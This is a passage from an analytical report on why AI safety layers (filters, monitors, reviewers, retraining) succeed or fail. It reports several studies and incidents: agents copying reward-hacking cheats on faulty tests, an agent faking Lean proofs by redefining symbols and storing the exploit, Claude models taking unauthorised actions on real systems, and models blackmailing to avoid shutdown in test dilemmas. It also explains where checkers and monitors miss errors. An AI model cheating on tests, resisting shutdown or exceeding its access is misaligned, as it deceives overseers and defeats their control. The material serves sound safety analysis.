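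A trait passed from a teacher to a student can persist as each student trains the next. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a fresh copy of Qwen on a teacher's number lists, then trained another fresh copy on that student's lists, and continued for ten generations in three separate chains. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers mentioned owls every time, the first-generation students 55.6% of the time and the tenth-generation students 21.1%. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers picked two of the three teachers for having most of their output pass the filter. Another teacher answered mostly in words, so too few of its lists passed the filter to transmit the trait.

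When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's standard instruction, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted towards those of the owl-loving teachers on every prompt. Adding one of these students' shifts to the original model, again without the instruction, made that model mention owls. If an intervention layer had found nothing to block in those students, that would not have been evidence that the trait was gone.

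### Cheating that spreads between agents

Other agents can change how an agent behaves without changing its weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, fixing each one's design and predictions in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

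Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then changed only the cheat's label. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when the record marked it as accepted, and most still copied it when it was marked as rejected. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

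In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. It is uncertain how many of them the example influenced. In a different experiment, the cheating rate with an empty record was 6% when the instructions did not mention acceptance and 44% when they said that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

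The reviewer judged the submissions almost perfectly, but it could only label them. The rejected code stayed in the record and showed the next agent how to pass the test. A layer that could delete the code would change what the next agent reads and might cancel this influence completely. Vaid leaves testing this to future research.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but the effect depended on timing. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when the system had already accepted it. Repeating the warning also helped. In a test where agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

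Vaid tested whether the influence lasts by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap that could be due to chance. The weights never changed, so the lasting influence must have been in the conversation. Blocking the first cheat would not have removed that influence, but a layer that can start a new conversation could remove most of it.

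Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of influence than the label experiments, because most of the cheating neighbours began cheating during the run and were not assigned to cheat. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating did not carry over in these networks.

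In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test and did not copy the cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than a GPT model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

Some evidence of such spread comes from outside these experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that learned exploits from other agents through a message board. It cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged a tendency they already had.

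### Errors that an agent or a team stores

A stored error can outlast the task that produced it. In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents worked together to write Lean proofs for 71 open problems. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made the statement trivially true without changing its text. The system's keyword filter blocked four Lean commands, but not the one for redefining symbols. The agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems less than an hour and a half after the start.

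The agent that discovered the exploit saved it in its own memory for future runs. The platform also automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good technique found fake proofs. According to DeepMind's account, quoted in Import AI (2026), the exploit spread first through this library and later through messages between agents. Some agents objected but could not stop the spread, and nobody was actively monitoring their channel for reporting problems.

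Adding the missing command to the filter would block new fake proofs that use the trick, but it would not delete the note, the library entries or what other agents had already read. A layer with permission to edit the memory and the library can remove the note and the entries if it can find every copy. A record of where data came from, like the graph FORGE keeps, would help identify later work that relied on them. Deleting an entry doesn't undo an action already taken because of it, such as publishing a false proof.

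What the agent stores probably matters as much as whether it stores anything. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied an accepted cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. The notes passed to a fresh agent had far less influence. Keeping working code may be riskier than keeping a written summary, although Vaid did not compare the two directly.

### Copies that run without the layer

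An intervention layer protects only the copies of a model it is applied to. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities, and that an error in another company's test environment had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where it ran without these safeguards and the testers had intended it to have internet access.

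Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which were prone to motivated reasoning and willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The missing safeguards might have stopped some of the actions, but they would not have removed either tendency. Removing a layer for testing therefore exposes any behavior it had been blocking, and the test environment has to contain that behavior instead.

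When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's filters and tool-call checks. The developer's layer cannot reach failures in those copies, just as it cannot reach failures in a stolen copy. A company that hosts the model for the public can add its own layer, but a person who wants harmful output can run a private copy without one.

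Refusals learned in training remain in the model when its weights are shared, but anyone who has the weights may be able to remove those refusals by training the model further or changing its activations. The developer has the most dependable control before release, when it decides what the model learns and whether to publish it.

### Correcting the model by training

Further training changes the weights, so it can reach errors that an output filter cannot, though the correction may be narrow. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They concluded that the misbehavior arose mainly because Claude 4's safety training examples were mostly chats without tools. When the model acted as an agent, it tended to fall back on what it had learned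 from its original training text, including science fiction about AI.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations that closely resembled those in the test, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large lowered it to about 1%.

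The researchers then trained the model on examples quite different from the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This dataset achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Misbehaviour remained at 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

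Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on the separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

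Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, had a broader effect. It cut blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although the material did not target blackmail. Improvements from training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning (training by reward). Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

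By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team took a less favourable view. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which show that well-chosen training can generalise to a limited set of tests on older models, but it suggests that such success is hard to repeat across everything a newer model does. Lindsey also reports a growing need to trace unwanted behaviour to its root cause, and retraining is most likely to work if developers know where the error entered.

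Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods against ten failures, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. However, the agents knew what to correct because all ten failures already had public benchmarks, and they would not have that guide for an error nobody has yet learned to measure.

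### Correcting repeatedly while the model learns

A single correction before release may not be enough for a model that keeps learning, because each round of learning can introduce new errors or enlarge old ones. Developers could instead use feedback, testing the model after each round, comparing its behaviour with what they want, and correcting it before the next round begins. Engineers steer spacecraft to Mars in this way, measuring the course and adjusting it during the flight, because no launch angle is accurate enough by itself.

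Suppose e(k) is a model's deviation from the wanted behaviour after round k, and u(k) is the correction that developers make before the next round. Let each round enlarge what remains by a fifth and add a small new error:

e(k+1) = 1.2[e(k) − u(k)] + 0.1

In an equation with invented numbers, a model that starts with no error has a deviation of about 18.7 after 20 rounds without correction. If developers remove half of the current deviation each round, it settles at 0.25, even if it starts at 1. The correction doesn't have to be precise, and it matters more than a perfect start. No one has established such an equation for a real model, so the argument is an analogy with control theory.

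Under the matching condition, training corrections could fail if the model has a second kind of error that they do not affect. If that error grows at the same rate as the first, it still reaches 18.7, however well the developers manage the first. Developers therefore need corrections for every kind of error that learning can introduce. Fine-tuning, steering vectors and direct edits to the weights offer many possible corrections, but a correction may not generalise beyond the cases used to make it.

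Developers also need tests that detect each kind of error before it grows too large. They can pause the learning while they run these tests, an advantage that spacecraft engineers lack. The approach also requires an initial model that is well behaved enough not to work against the corrections.

The results of Kutasov and colleagues also show that if developers train against a test in every round, its score may approach zero while the underlying tendency remains. The test then no longer provides the feedback needed to correct that tendency. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training and checking that those scores improve too. Once they start training against one of these tests, they need to replace it with a new one.

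## Failures that pass through the channel unseen or too late

Developers who could correct an error by retraining won't do so if none of their tests reveals it. Layers that act on a running model also miss failures they could stop, or detect them too late. ChatGPT Health could show a crisis banner but didn't when the message included normal test results. Claude Code's auto mode let through some harmful commands that it could have stopped. LlamaGuard's alarm often came too late for a recovery policy that could otherwise have steered the car to safety.

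The matching condition doesn't explain these failures, because in each case the layer had an action that would have worked. Even if most failures are like this, the condition helps engineers choose a repair. Improving a monitor won't help with a stolen copy of a model, because the layer has no channel to that copy. The banner failed to appear even though the layer had a channel, so adding another would not have fixed the problem. In cases like that, the engineer has to find out whether the layer lacked a signal, the time to act or the force to change the outcome.

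### No signal

A system is observable if an engineer can work out its internal state from its measured outputs over time. Observability is separate from controllability, so a controller may be able to correct an error that it cannot detect.

For example, a motor can move a cart to any spot, but if the cart has a speedometer and no position sensor, the controller can't tell how far it is from its target, because the speed readings would be the same wherever it started. This is only an analogy for language models, since no known equation links a wrong answer to the evidence a checker receives, but the errors the checker misses can still be counted.

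Suppose a model gets 10% of items wrong and a checker misses 20% of the wrong answers. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and the checker misses 20 of those, or 2% of the total. This assumes that the checker's misses are independent of how hard the item is.

Now suppose the checker misses 10% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones. On a test set where four wrong answers are to easy questions for every one to a hard question, it still misses 20% on average. But if the model gets only hard questions wrong, the checker misses 60 of the 100 errors in 1,000 answers, so 6% of all answers are undetected errors. The miss rate is higher than the published 20% because that figure was measured on a different mix of errors.

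*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured the share of a model's errors that a checker misses. Qwen2.5 models of several sizes solved school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged each solution without access to the correct answer. It missed 12% of the errors made by the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those made by a 14-billion-parameter model, presumably because the larger model's mistakes were subtler.

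A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, so the total number that go undetected can still fall. If the error rate dropped from 40% to 5% while the share of errors missed rose from 12% to 55%, undetected errors would fall from 4.8% of answers to about 2.8%. An engineer who still assumed that 12% of errors were missed would expect 0.6%.

On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o mini with a stronger checker, GPT-4.1, cut the share of wrong answers missed from 42% to about 5%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong, but about 37 of every 46 answers it rejected must have been wrong.

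Operators can't learn from the checker's own reports what share of errors it misses. In another experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model on corrections to the answers that GPT-4o mini had rejected. GPT-4o mini's checks put the error rate among delivered answers at about 3% throughout, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%, and the retraining was making the model worse. This was a single training run, but the gap is too wide to be an accident of that run.

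### Models that make the same mistakes

A checker is likely to miss a model's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company. Some of the agreement may come from questions with one tempting wrong option, but a shared mistake gets past the checker whatever its cause.

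Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure similarity as

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree 82% of the time, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

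Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, similarity (κ) between models from different developers rose with accuracy. They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. They note that they showed correlation, not causation, and measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

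More recent models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two replies. On 400 pairs, each model was right 91–93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second is wrong where the first is wrong is

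p + ρ(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60

For independent judges, the chance would be 0.08. The result matches the 60% in the worked case, although here both models judge and neither checks the other's work.

Wrong labels in the test set could explain part of this, because three judges who all answered a mislabeled pair correctly would appear to share an error. Randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely altered the correlation among ten open models. But those models were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels matter much less for them than for judges who are wrong on 8%.

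Correlation also limits what a panel of judges can add. A panel of n judges with average correlation ρ carries about as much statistical information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. For the three leading models this is 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and got 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always. The correct answers were the majority views of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

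More independence doesn't guarantee better decisions. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker open ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

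Another approach is to accept an answer only if several checks in a row approve it. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates the resulting error rate when half of the answers are wrong to begin with and each check misses 30% of errors on average. After five independent checks, 0.24% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, 4.7% would be wrong, about twenty times the rate, because the errors that survive the early checks are the ones most likely to survive the later ones. If some errors pass every check of a given kind, adding more checks of that kind never removes them.

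Han recommends checks that differ in model family or in the evidence they use. Different evidence is probably the better choice, since Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a simple check of this kind, which requires every sum of money an agent states to appear in a tool result or follow from tool results by arithmetic. The check raised no false alarms in 25 normal runs and caught a planted figure at the step where it appeared. Statistical monitors of the agents' behaviour caught only one of three fabrications that had not been planted. The tests were very small, and the check would miss a sum copied from the wrong customer's record.

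### Work that nobody can grade reliably

Different evidence may not exist for some tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) considers plans to have AI agents do more of the research on whether the next model is safe. The developer can withhold that model, so the channel exists, but the decision depends on a safety assessment that may be wrong without anyone noticing. Some parts of the assessment, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one, have no clear criteria, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed.

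Training rewards work that reviewers approve, so the errors that remain are concentrated where reviewers are weakest, even if no agent sabotages the research. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors and reviewers catch 80. If training eliminates 70 of the kind they catch, 30 errors remain, including all 20 that reviewers miss. The reports contain fewer errors, but the share that reviewers miss has risen from 20% to 67%. Bowkis and colleagues add that training could make errors harder to spot over time.

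Combining many studies doesn't necessarily help. If ten studies suggest that a model is safe but all rest on one assumption with a 5% chance of being false, there is at least a 5% chance that none of them is informative. An eleventh study of the same kind would not lower that chance. Agents that share weights and training data may share more such assumptions than human researchers do, and they can produce far more studies for reviewers to read.

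Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research, unlike most sciences, cannot rely on later experiments to expose earlier mistakes, because a mistake might come to light only after the developer had released a dangerous model. They have not measured this risk, and they accept that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch. A limited release could also provide some feedback at lower risk, so their argument is strongest for failures that appear only once a model has wide powers. They suggest testing review methods on tasks that experts can grade but non-experts can't, which would at least show how much non-expert reviewers miss.

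### No time

A correct alarm prevents harm only if the layer can act on it before the harm becomes irreversible. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish supervision before, during and after a system's operation. Applied to a single reply or action, the timing determines which harms a check can still prevent:

| When the check happens | Harm it can still prevent | Harm it can't prevent |
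|---|---|---|
| Before release | Any harm that requires the reply or action to go out | Harm caused by waiting |
| During streaming | Harm that depends on text not yet sent | Disclosure of what the user has already read |
| Afterwards | Repetition, and harm that someone can reverse | Harm that is already permanent |

If a reply streams at 50 tokens a second and the check takes half a second, the user receives about 25 more tokens before the stream stops, which is enough to contain a password. Holding every token back for half a second prevents this, provided the checker can detect the danger from the first harmful token. If it needs ten lines of context, the user has already read those lines. Checking the complete reply before sending any of it avoids this, but the wait can do harm if the user needs advice in an emergency.

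Review afterwards can still undo some harm. Banks sometimes catch fraud late but in time to reverse the payment. If a bank could recall payments for 24 hours, a review every six hours could prevent the loss, while a weekly review would usually come too late. Review can't make a recipient forget a leaked secret, but it can lead the operator to stop the agent from leaking another.

Some systems act too fast for anyone to supervise each step. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, whose limits engineers program in advance. This works because the engineers know the system and its operating conditions well, but the conditions an AI agent will meet are much harder to specify. Even with several minutes to review an agent's change to a large program, a person may not understand its effects, so automated tests are more useful there than live approval.

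### Too little force

Some layers may warn of a failure but not stop it. Manheim and Homewood use "control" to mean measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They point out that an alert can prevent a failure only if it leads to such a measure.

In the worked case, suppose the checker flags 80 of the 100 wrong answers but can only warn, and people act on half of its warnings. They stop 40 errors, and the other 60 get through, which is 6% of all answers. Shared blind spots produced the same rate, but the remedy here is different. A perfect checker that could only warn would flag all 100 errors, and people would stop 50, so 5% would still get through. Giving the original checker the power to stop answers would lower the figure to 2%.

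The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments recognised almost every cheat but could only label it. Other layers can delay an action but not cancel it, which helps only if someone makes a decision during the delay. Adding a person with formal authority doesn't necessarily make the layer better able to stop an action. Manheim and Homewood warn that people sometimes have the job of approving a decision the system has already made, which gives only an appearance of supervision. Greater authority also makes false alarms more harmful, because they block legitimate work instead of just being a nuisance.

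### Acting on a bound for unseen risk

If a layer can't see every error, it could keep a safety margin for the ones it misses. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose allowing an action x only if

S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε

S(x) estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly, based on its past behaviour. B(x) is meant to be an upper limit on the risk that a single action doesn't reveal, and ε is a safety margin. B combines drift in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and harmless-looking actions that form a dangerous sequence, all of which the system tracks over time.

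B is an upper limit only if the three parts cover every important risk. Marín and Chaudhary conjecture that they do, but name possible exceptions, such as a model that has learned the wrong goal. The estimates also come from observed behaviour, so B stays low for an agent that has made the same mistake since its first day, because it shows no drift. A sliding mode controller also relies on an assumed limit, but if the disturbance exceeds that limit, the state leaves the sliding line and the controller can measure the departure. There is no comparable signal when B is too low.

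Their two worked examples, calculated from assumed numbers, expose further weaknesses. In the first, an agent attempts five transfers of $4,800 to one account, each just below the $5,000 threshold for a second approval. The system blocks the fifth, after $19,200 has gone. The overall safety index barely moves from its starting value of 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. A separate rule written for this known kind of fraud triggers the block, so the example doesn't show that the system can limit a risk nobody anticipated.

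In the second example, an agent that screens loan applications gradually starts rejecting more people from a minority group. After 300 decisions, the fairness measure is about 157 decisions from its warning zone and 181 from its limit. The index averages this measure with two healthy ones and forecasts 1,219 decisions before trouble. Marín and Chaudhary call such forecasts conservative, but overestimating the time left is the dangerous error. A separate target for the difference between groups triggers the intervention. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge the weakness and suggest forecasting each measure separately, which would largely fix it here.

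The system can automatically tighten its limits but not loosen them, and it can always stop the agent. Marín and Chaudhary prove that it therefore never runs out of permitted actions, but they count stopping the agent as acceptable, which it isn't if the agent is steering a car. They report no measured detection rates, and they note that the true outcomes needed to tune the thresholds may arrive months after the decision.

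Random audits give a firmer bound. If an auditor with evidence the layer doesn't have checks 300 randomly chosen answers that the layer accepted and finds no errors, the error rate among accepted answers is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The bound covers only errors that the auditor can recognise, so it helps little with the safety assessments that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

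## How to classify a failure and estimate what remains

An audit can show how many errors get past a layer, but not whether a better monitor would stop them. To find that out, an engineer has to trace each failure from its source to the harm.

### Questions to ask, in order

The test applies to one failure, one harm and one layer at a time.

1. Where does the error enter? It may enter through a prompt, the weights, the agent's memory, another agent's work or the rule that the layer enforces.
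2. What carries it to the harm? The carrier may be a reply, a tool call, a shared file or a person's decision.
3. Can the layer change that carrier? If not, the failure is unreachable.
4. Does the change remove the error's whole effect, or does it only protect one outcome? If it removes the whole effect, the failure is matched. If it protects only one outcome, the failure is unmatched.
5. Can the layer detect the error, in time, and with enough authority to act? The answer doesn't alter the verdict, but it determines how often the layer succeeds.

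An engineer who starts with detection may spend months improving a monitor for a failure that none of the layer's actions can affect.

Chemical engineers ask similar questions about the safety equipment around tanks and reactors. Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, explains that a protection layer must "Detect, Decide, Deflect", and that it must be big, strong, fast and smart enough to prevent the accident. It must also be independent of whatever caused the problem. An alarm alone doesn't qualify, because an operator still has to respond and close a valve. The operator's training and the state of the valve are therefore part of the layer.

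The classification depends on how the engineer describes the harm. For a false answer, the table includes both the false belief and the lack of a true answer as harms.

| Failure | Layer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | Output filter | Matched | The harm requires the reply to arrive |
| Destructive tool call | Tool-call check | Matched | Nothing changes until the call runs, and doing nothing is safe |
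| False answer | Output filter | Unmatched | Blocking prevents a false belief but supplies no true answer |
| Missing warning | Output filter | Unreachable | A filter that only removes text can't add the warning |
| Learned bad trait | Output filter | Unmatched | The filter blocks single replies, and the trait stays in the weights |
| Cheating picked up from another agent | Reviewer that rejects work | Unmatched | The rejected example stays where other agents can read it |
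| Biased pattern across many decisions | Check on each decision | Matched, but unseen | Each decision looks acceptable, and only the totals reveal the bias |
| Wrong rule | Tool-call check that enforces it | Unreachable | The check itself carries the error to the harm |
| Over-reliance by users | Output filter | Unmatched | The filter can change the text but not the user's habits |
| Unwrapped route | Any layer missing from that route | Unreachable | The layer never receives the request |

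Some of these classifications change if the layer can do more. A missing warning becomes a matched failure if the layer can insert the right warning. Copied cheating might become one too if the layer can delete a cheat from the shared record before anyone reads it.

Detecting bias can require comparing many decisions. Suppose a lending agent approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 equally qualified applicants from another. Each rejection may be defensible by itself, so a check that examines one application at a time finds nothing to stop. A check that keeps totals can detect the gap, but it must also be authorized to send rejected applications for a second decision, because blocking a rejection doesn't approve the loan.

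Improving the monitor doesn't help with a wrong rule, because a check that enforces the rule perfectly also reproduces its mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and parts whose goals agree with those of the whole. A check with a wrong rule can meet the first two requirements, but it fails the third because its goal differs from its owner's. Whoever writes the rules has to correct the mistake.

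Dowell describes a close parallel to the unwrapped route, a safety valve that closes when the liquid in a vessel runs low. If someone has left open the bypass pipe around the valve, closing the valve achieves nothing. Engineers often calculate such a system's reliability from the sensor, the logic and the valve alone. In Dowell's experience, very few systems rated at the second or third level of reliability deliver more than the first, because the calculation leaves out human errors such as an open bypass. Similarly, if 95% of failures occur on routes an AI layer covers and the layer catches 99% of those, it misses about 6% of all failures, and about 5 of those 6 percentage points come from the routes it doesn't cover.

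### The residual failure rate

The verdicts sort failures by kind. To estimate how many remain, let

residual failure rate = p(1 − m·r·a)

Here p is the failure rate without the layer, m is the share of failures that pass through the layer's channel, r is the share of those that the layer catches in time, and a is the share of catches that repair the harm. Reliability engineers call the product m·r·a "coverage". *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Dugan and Trivedi, 1989) defines coverage as the probability that a system recovers when a fault occurs.

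With illustrative values of p = 2%, m = 0.7, r = 0.95 and a = 1, 200 of 10,000 cases would fail without the layer. The channel carries 140 of those failures, and the layer catches and repairs 133 of them. The other 67 remain because 60 never pass through the channel and the monitor misses 7.

| Change | m | r | Residual rate | Floor, p(1 − m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.67% | 0.60% |
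| Better monitor | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.61% | 0.60% |
| Wider channel | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.385% | 0.30% |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.32% | 0.30% |

The floor is the rate that would remain if the layer caught and repaired every failure in its channel. In this example, a perfect monitor would lower the rate by only 0.07 points.

The second and third rows compare improvements of different sizes, since the better monitor raises r by 0.04 and the wider channel raises m by 0.15. If m also rose by only 0.04, the residual rate would be 0.59%, barely better than the 0.61% from the better monitor. Widening the channel wins mainly because m has more room to rise. If the monitor caught only half of the failures in the channel, improving it would be the better choice.

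To estimate m, an engineer can collect past failures and classify each one using the questions above. If 70 of 100 sampled failures are in the channel, the 95% range for m is roughly 0.61 to 0.79, which puts the floor between 0.42% and 0.78%. That uncertainty is several times larger than the gain from the better monitor. An estimate based on the layer's own logs is also likely to be too high, because failures that bypass the layer aren't recorded there.

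Similarly, r has to come from a test on failures in the channel, with the same mix of easy and hard failures that occurs when the layer is in use.

The formula also counts every failure equally, so a single average could obscure a rare but catastrophic failure outside the channel when there are many trivial ones inside it. *Overview of Conditional Modifiers*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a standard method that combines how often a cause occurs, how often each protection layer fails and how severe the consequence is. An AI developer can do the same by calculating a residual rate for each kind of failure, multiplying it by the harm of one such failure, and adding the results.

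### Adding the harm of false interventions

A layer also does harm when it interferes with acceptable work. Let f be the share of acceptable cases in which it does so, and c the harm of one false intervention, measured in failures. If c is 0.1, ten false interventions are as bad as one failure. The total harm per case is then

p(1 − m·r·a) + (1 − p)·f·c

With the original values, f = 1% and c = 0.1, the total is 0.67% + 0.10%, or about 0.77%. If lowering the monitor's threshold raises r to 0.99 but doubles f to 2%, the residual rate falls to 0.61%, but the total rises to 0.81%. The change would be worthwhile only if c were below about 0.06.

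The layer as a whole does more good than harm if f·c is less than p·m·r·a/(1 − p), which here is about 1.4%. The limit is much stricter for rare failures. If one request in 100,000 sought help with a weapon and the layer wrongly refused 0.05% of the others, it would do more good than harm only if a false refusal were less than about one seventy-fifth as harmful as a successful weapon request, which few people would doubt. The same numbers would probably rule out a layer that guards against mild rudeness.

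Intervening in a real failure can also do harm. Dugan and Trivedi found that trying to recover from a temporary fault could make a system less reliable than disconnecting the affected part, unless fault detection was nearly perfect. A recovery attempt may produce an error that nobody detects.

A similar risk arises when a checker rejects an answer and the model tries again. Suppose a model is wrong 40% of the time, and a checker misses 20% of its wrong answers but never rejects a right one. If the system withholds rejected answers, the user gets a right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 8% of the time. If the system allows one retry, and the second attempt is as likely to be right as the first, right answers rise to 79% and wrong ones to nearly 11%. The retry helps if a missing answer is a serious problem, but not if a wrong answer is much worse than none.

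### Several layers

Adding a second or third monitor changes r and f together. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* gives the formulas for layers that work independently, where the system raises an alarm if any of them does. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) writes dᵢ for the share of attacks that layer i detects and fᵢ for its false-alarm rate:

share of attacks missed = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − d_L)

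false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_L)

Three layers that each detect 80% of attacks and raise false alarms 2% of the time would together miss 0.8% of attacks and raise false alarms 5.9% of the time. If all three check the same replies, m stays at 0.7 and the residual rate in the example would still be 0.61%, because the extra checks don't affect failures outside the channel.

Shared blind spots also limit what adding layers can guarantee. According to *SAGE* (2026), if an event that degrades every layer at once has a probability of up to γ, the guaranteed upper bound on the probability that all layers miss the same failure never falls below γ, however many layers are added.

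Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether seven alignment techniques, mostly training methods, would fail under seven conditions, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. They argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest. The residual formula supports a similar choice between layers, because a mediocre check on a route that has none can prevent more failures than an excellent check on a route that already has one.

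### When the assumptions fail

The formula and the matching condition both describe a layer added to an otherwise unchanged system. They rest on three assumptions: the errors don't depend on the layer, the effects of the error and the correction add together, and the channel stays fixed.

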